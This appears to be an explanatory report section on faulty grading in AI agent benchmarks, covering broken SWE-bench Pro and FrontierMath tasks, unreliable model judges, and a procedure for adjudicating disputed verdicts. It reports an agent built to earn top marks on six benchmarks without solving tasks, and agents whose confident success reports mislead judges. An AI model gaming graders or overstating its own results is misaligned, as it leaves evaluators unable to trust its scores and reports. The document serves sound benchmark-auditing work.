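A narrow test can also favour an agent that remembers the answer. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter, and used it. An equally capable agent that had never seen the later version would probably have failed. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

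### Missing requirements, wrong answers and changed websites

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and studying earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

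Some of these tasks have the opposite fault, because their tests check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Excluding these tasks leaves roughly 23% to 25% in which strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions could cause correct work to fail. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two audits used different definitions, but both found a large problem.

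Even mathematics problems with a single right answer can have a faulty oracle. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares a model's answer with a stored one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the second version, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set.

The smaller number dates from around the launch in late 2024, less than two years before the second version. The larger number emerged after an AI-assisted review, which had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The 42% is the share of problems that were faulty, not the share of verdicts that were wrong, and some corrections may not have changed any model's score.

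An oracle can also be right at first and go wrong later. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, includes 46 Chrome tasks, some of which use live websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that 13 of the 46 tasks broke because the sites changed their layout, addresses or functions. As a result, a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

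If the oracle is a language model, its verdict may depend on wording or chance. *Veritas* (2026) examines the single model that judges answers in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. In 47 of 500 tasks, the judge rejected a correct answer after it was reworded. In 72, it gave different verdicts on identical input.

### When wrong work passes

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* also introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of common faults, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in how they checked outcomes, and seven had faults in their tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed ask for something the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. The check correctly accepts an unchanged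 database, but a pass doesn't show that the agent knew the rules.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests. They had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran these on both the developers' repairs and the agents' patches. When a repair and a patch behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had checked too little. One task asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in either of two lists. The original test covered only the case where both lists had missing values at once. One agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only one list had missing values.

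Yu and colleagues found that 36 tasks had insufficient tests and that the program that reads the test results had a fault. After fixing both, they counted 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had passed. The top agent on the Verified leaderboard fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up, which had lost fewer patches. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), stronger tests from a later project called SWE-ABS reject about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions change rank.

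However, stronger tests can introduce false failures. *TestJack* (2026) describes a new test that the reference solution passed and all 30 audited solutions failed. The task instructions allowed two readings, and all 30 solutions had followed the one that the reference solution didn't use, so the failures came from the ambiguity rather than from bugs.

METR had maintainers review 265 AI patches that had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches. Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so they were false passes. Others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

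The most extreme false passes come from a scan by researchers at UC Berkeley in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the graders of six out of eight agent benchmarks gave full or nearly full marks to an agent that had solved no tasks. A high score on those benchmarks therefore needs other evidence behind it. The agent was built to pass without solving tasks, so the scan doesn't show that the systems on public leaderboards got their scores this way.

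### Why auditing only failures raises scores

People are much more likely to ask for a review when their agent fails than when it passes. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, and 500 are right. The oracle wrongly fails 50 of the right runs and wrongly passes 50 of the wrong runs. These errors cancel out, so the recorded score of 50% is correct. Auditors who never make a mistake would change the score as follows.

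| Runs that the auditors review | Wrong verdicts left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| Failures only | 50 | 55% |
| Passes only | 50 | 45% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

Reviewing only the failures halves the number of wrong verdicts but makes the score less accurate, because it turns false failures into passes and leaves the false passes uncorrected. Reviewing only the runs in which the self-check disagreed with a failing oracle has the same bias, because it also leaves out every run that passed.

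Many audits check for scoring errors in only one direction. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 runs, all scored as failures, and acknowledges that such a sample can't show how often a pass is wrong. OpenAI's February audit started from problems that a model often failed, so repairing only those would mostly raise scores. Yu and colleagues reviewed only passes, so their corrections could only lower scores.

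Auditors can also test for both errors at once by giving the oracle solutions they know to be right or wrong. *Veritas* reports that 27 of 82 official graders in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. In tau2-bench, the graders for 33 of 146 tasks accepted a solution that was only nearly right, although they rejected an agent that did nothing.

### How to adjudicate a disputed verdict

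A passed self-check can be a good reason to ask for a review, but it shouldn't influence the result. The adjudicator named in the contract can proceed as follows.

1. Freeze the original verdict. Save the agent's work, the oracle's output and the exact version of the oracle, and record any correction next to the old verdict instead of replacing it.

2. Hide the agent's identity and self-report. METR's maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. Hiding the closing message matters too, because confident messages misled the model judges that Advani tested.

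3. Compare the oracle with the written task. For each thing the oracle demands, look for a basis in the instructions or the existing code. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers form their own judgment from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis.

4. Run the oracle on known solutions, as its builders should have done before release. Include a correct solution that works differently from the reference, since a narrow test will always accept the reference.

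5. Sample passes as well as failures, and weight the results. If an agent has 900 passes and 100 failures, and the adjudicator reviews 50 of each, every reviewed pass stands for 18 runs and every reviewed failure for two. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis, used a similar method for part of its audit. Experts who worked under a frozen protocol agreed with the benchmark's labels in 55 of 60 cases.

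6. Correct the oracle and not just the disputed verdict. Someone who doesn't know which agents would benefit should write the new check, then validate it like the first one.

7. Give the corrected oracle a new version number and regrade every agent. If the instructions have changed, the agents need to attempt the task again.

Epoch AI followed most of the last step in January 2026, when it found faults in two FrontierMath problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade its stored answers. The other was in the problem statement, and Epoch reran that problem only for models that had scored above 10%. This saved money but gave weaker models no chance to gain the point.

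Language models can help find faulty oracles. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. But models also raise many false alarms. In *Veritas*, a second model rejected 565 of the first model's findings, usually because the supposed fault was intentional or less serious than reported. A model's finding, much like an agent's self-check, is therefore a reason to run a test or ask a person.

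### One dispute and its possible results

Suppose an agent adds types to pyreverse's diagrams without creating a function called `get_annotation`. The agent's own tests pass and it reports success, but the hidden tests import that function, so they stop with an import error. The evaluators record a failure, and the agent's developer asks for a review.

The adjudicator leaves the recorded failure unchanged and receives the patch without the agent's name or closing message. The oracle is faulty because the reference solution passes only by containing `get_annotation`, a function the request doesn't mention. The patch could still be wrong, so an engineer who hasn't seen it writes a new test that runs pyreverse on the user's example and reads the diagram.

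If the diagram still shows `a` without a type, the adjudicator upholds the failure. The agent might have handled and tested only variables without a default value, while the user's example has the default `None`. The original verdict was correct, though for a bad reason. The evaluators should still replace the test, because it may have failed other agents that did the work properly.

If the diagram shows the type correctly, the adjudicator changes the result to a pass. The evaluators publish the corrected oracle under a new version number and run it on every agent's stored patch. Other agents may also gain a pass, including some whose developers never complained. An agent that passed the old tests could lose its pass if the new test finds a bug.

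Finally, it may be impossible to write a fair test. The user asked for "something like" `a : String`, but the type hint in the code is `str`. A test could accept both spellings. But engineers who read only the request might disagree about whether the diagram must show that `a` can be `None`, and then any test would enforce one side's reading. Rewriting the request would settle the question, but it would change the task, so every agent would have to attempt it again.

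If the evaluators don't want to do that, they should withdraw the task for every agent, including those that passed. An agent that had passed 400 of 500 tasks but failed this one would go from 80.0% to 80.2%. An agent with the same score that had passed it would drop to 399 of 499, just under 80.0%.
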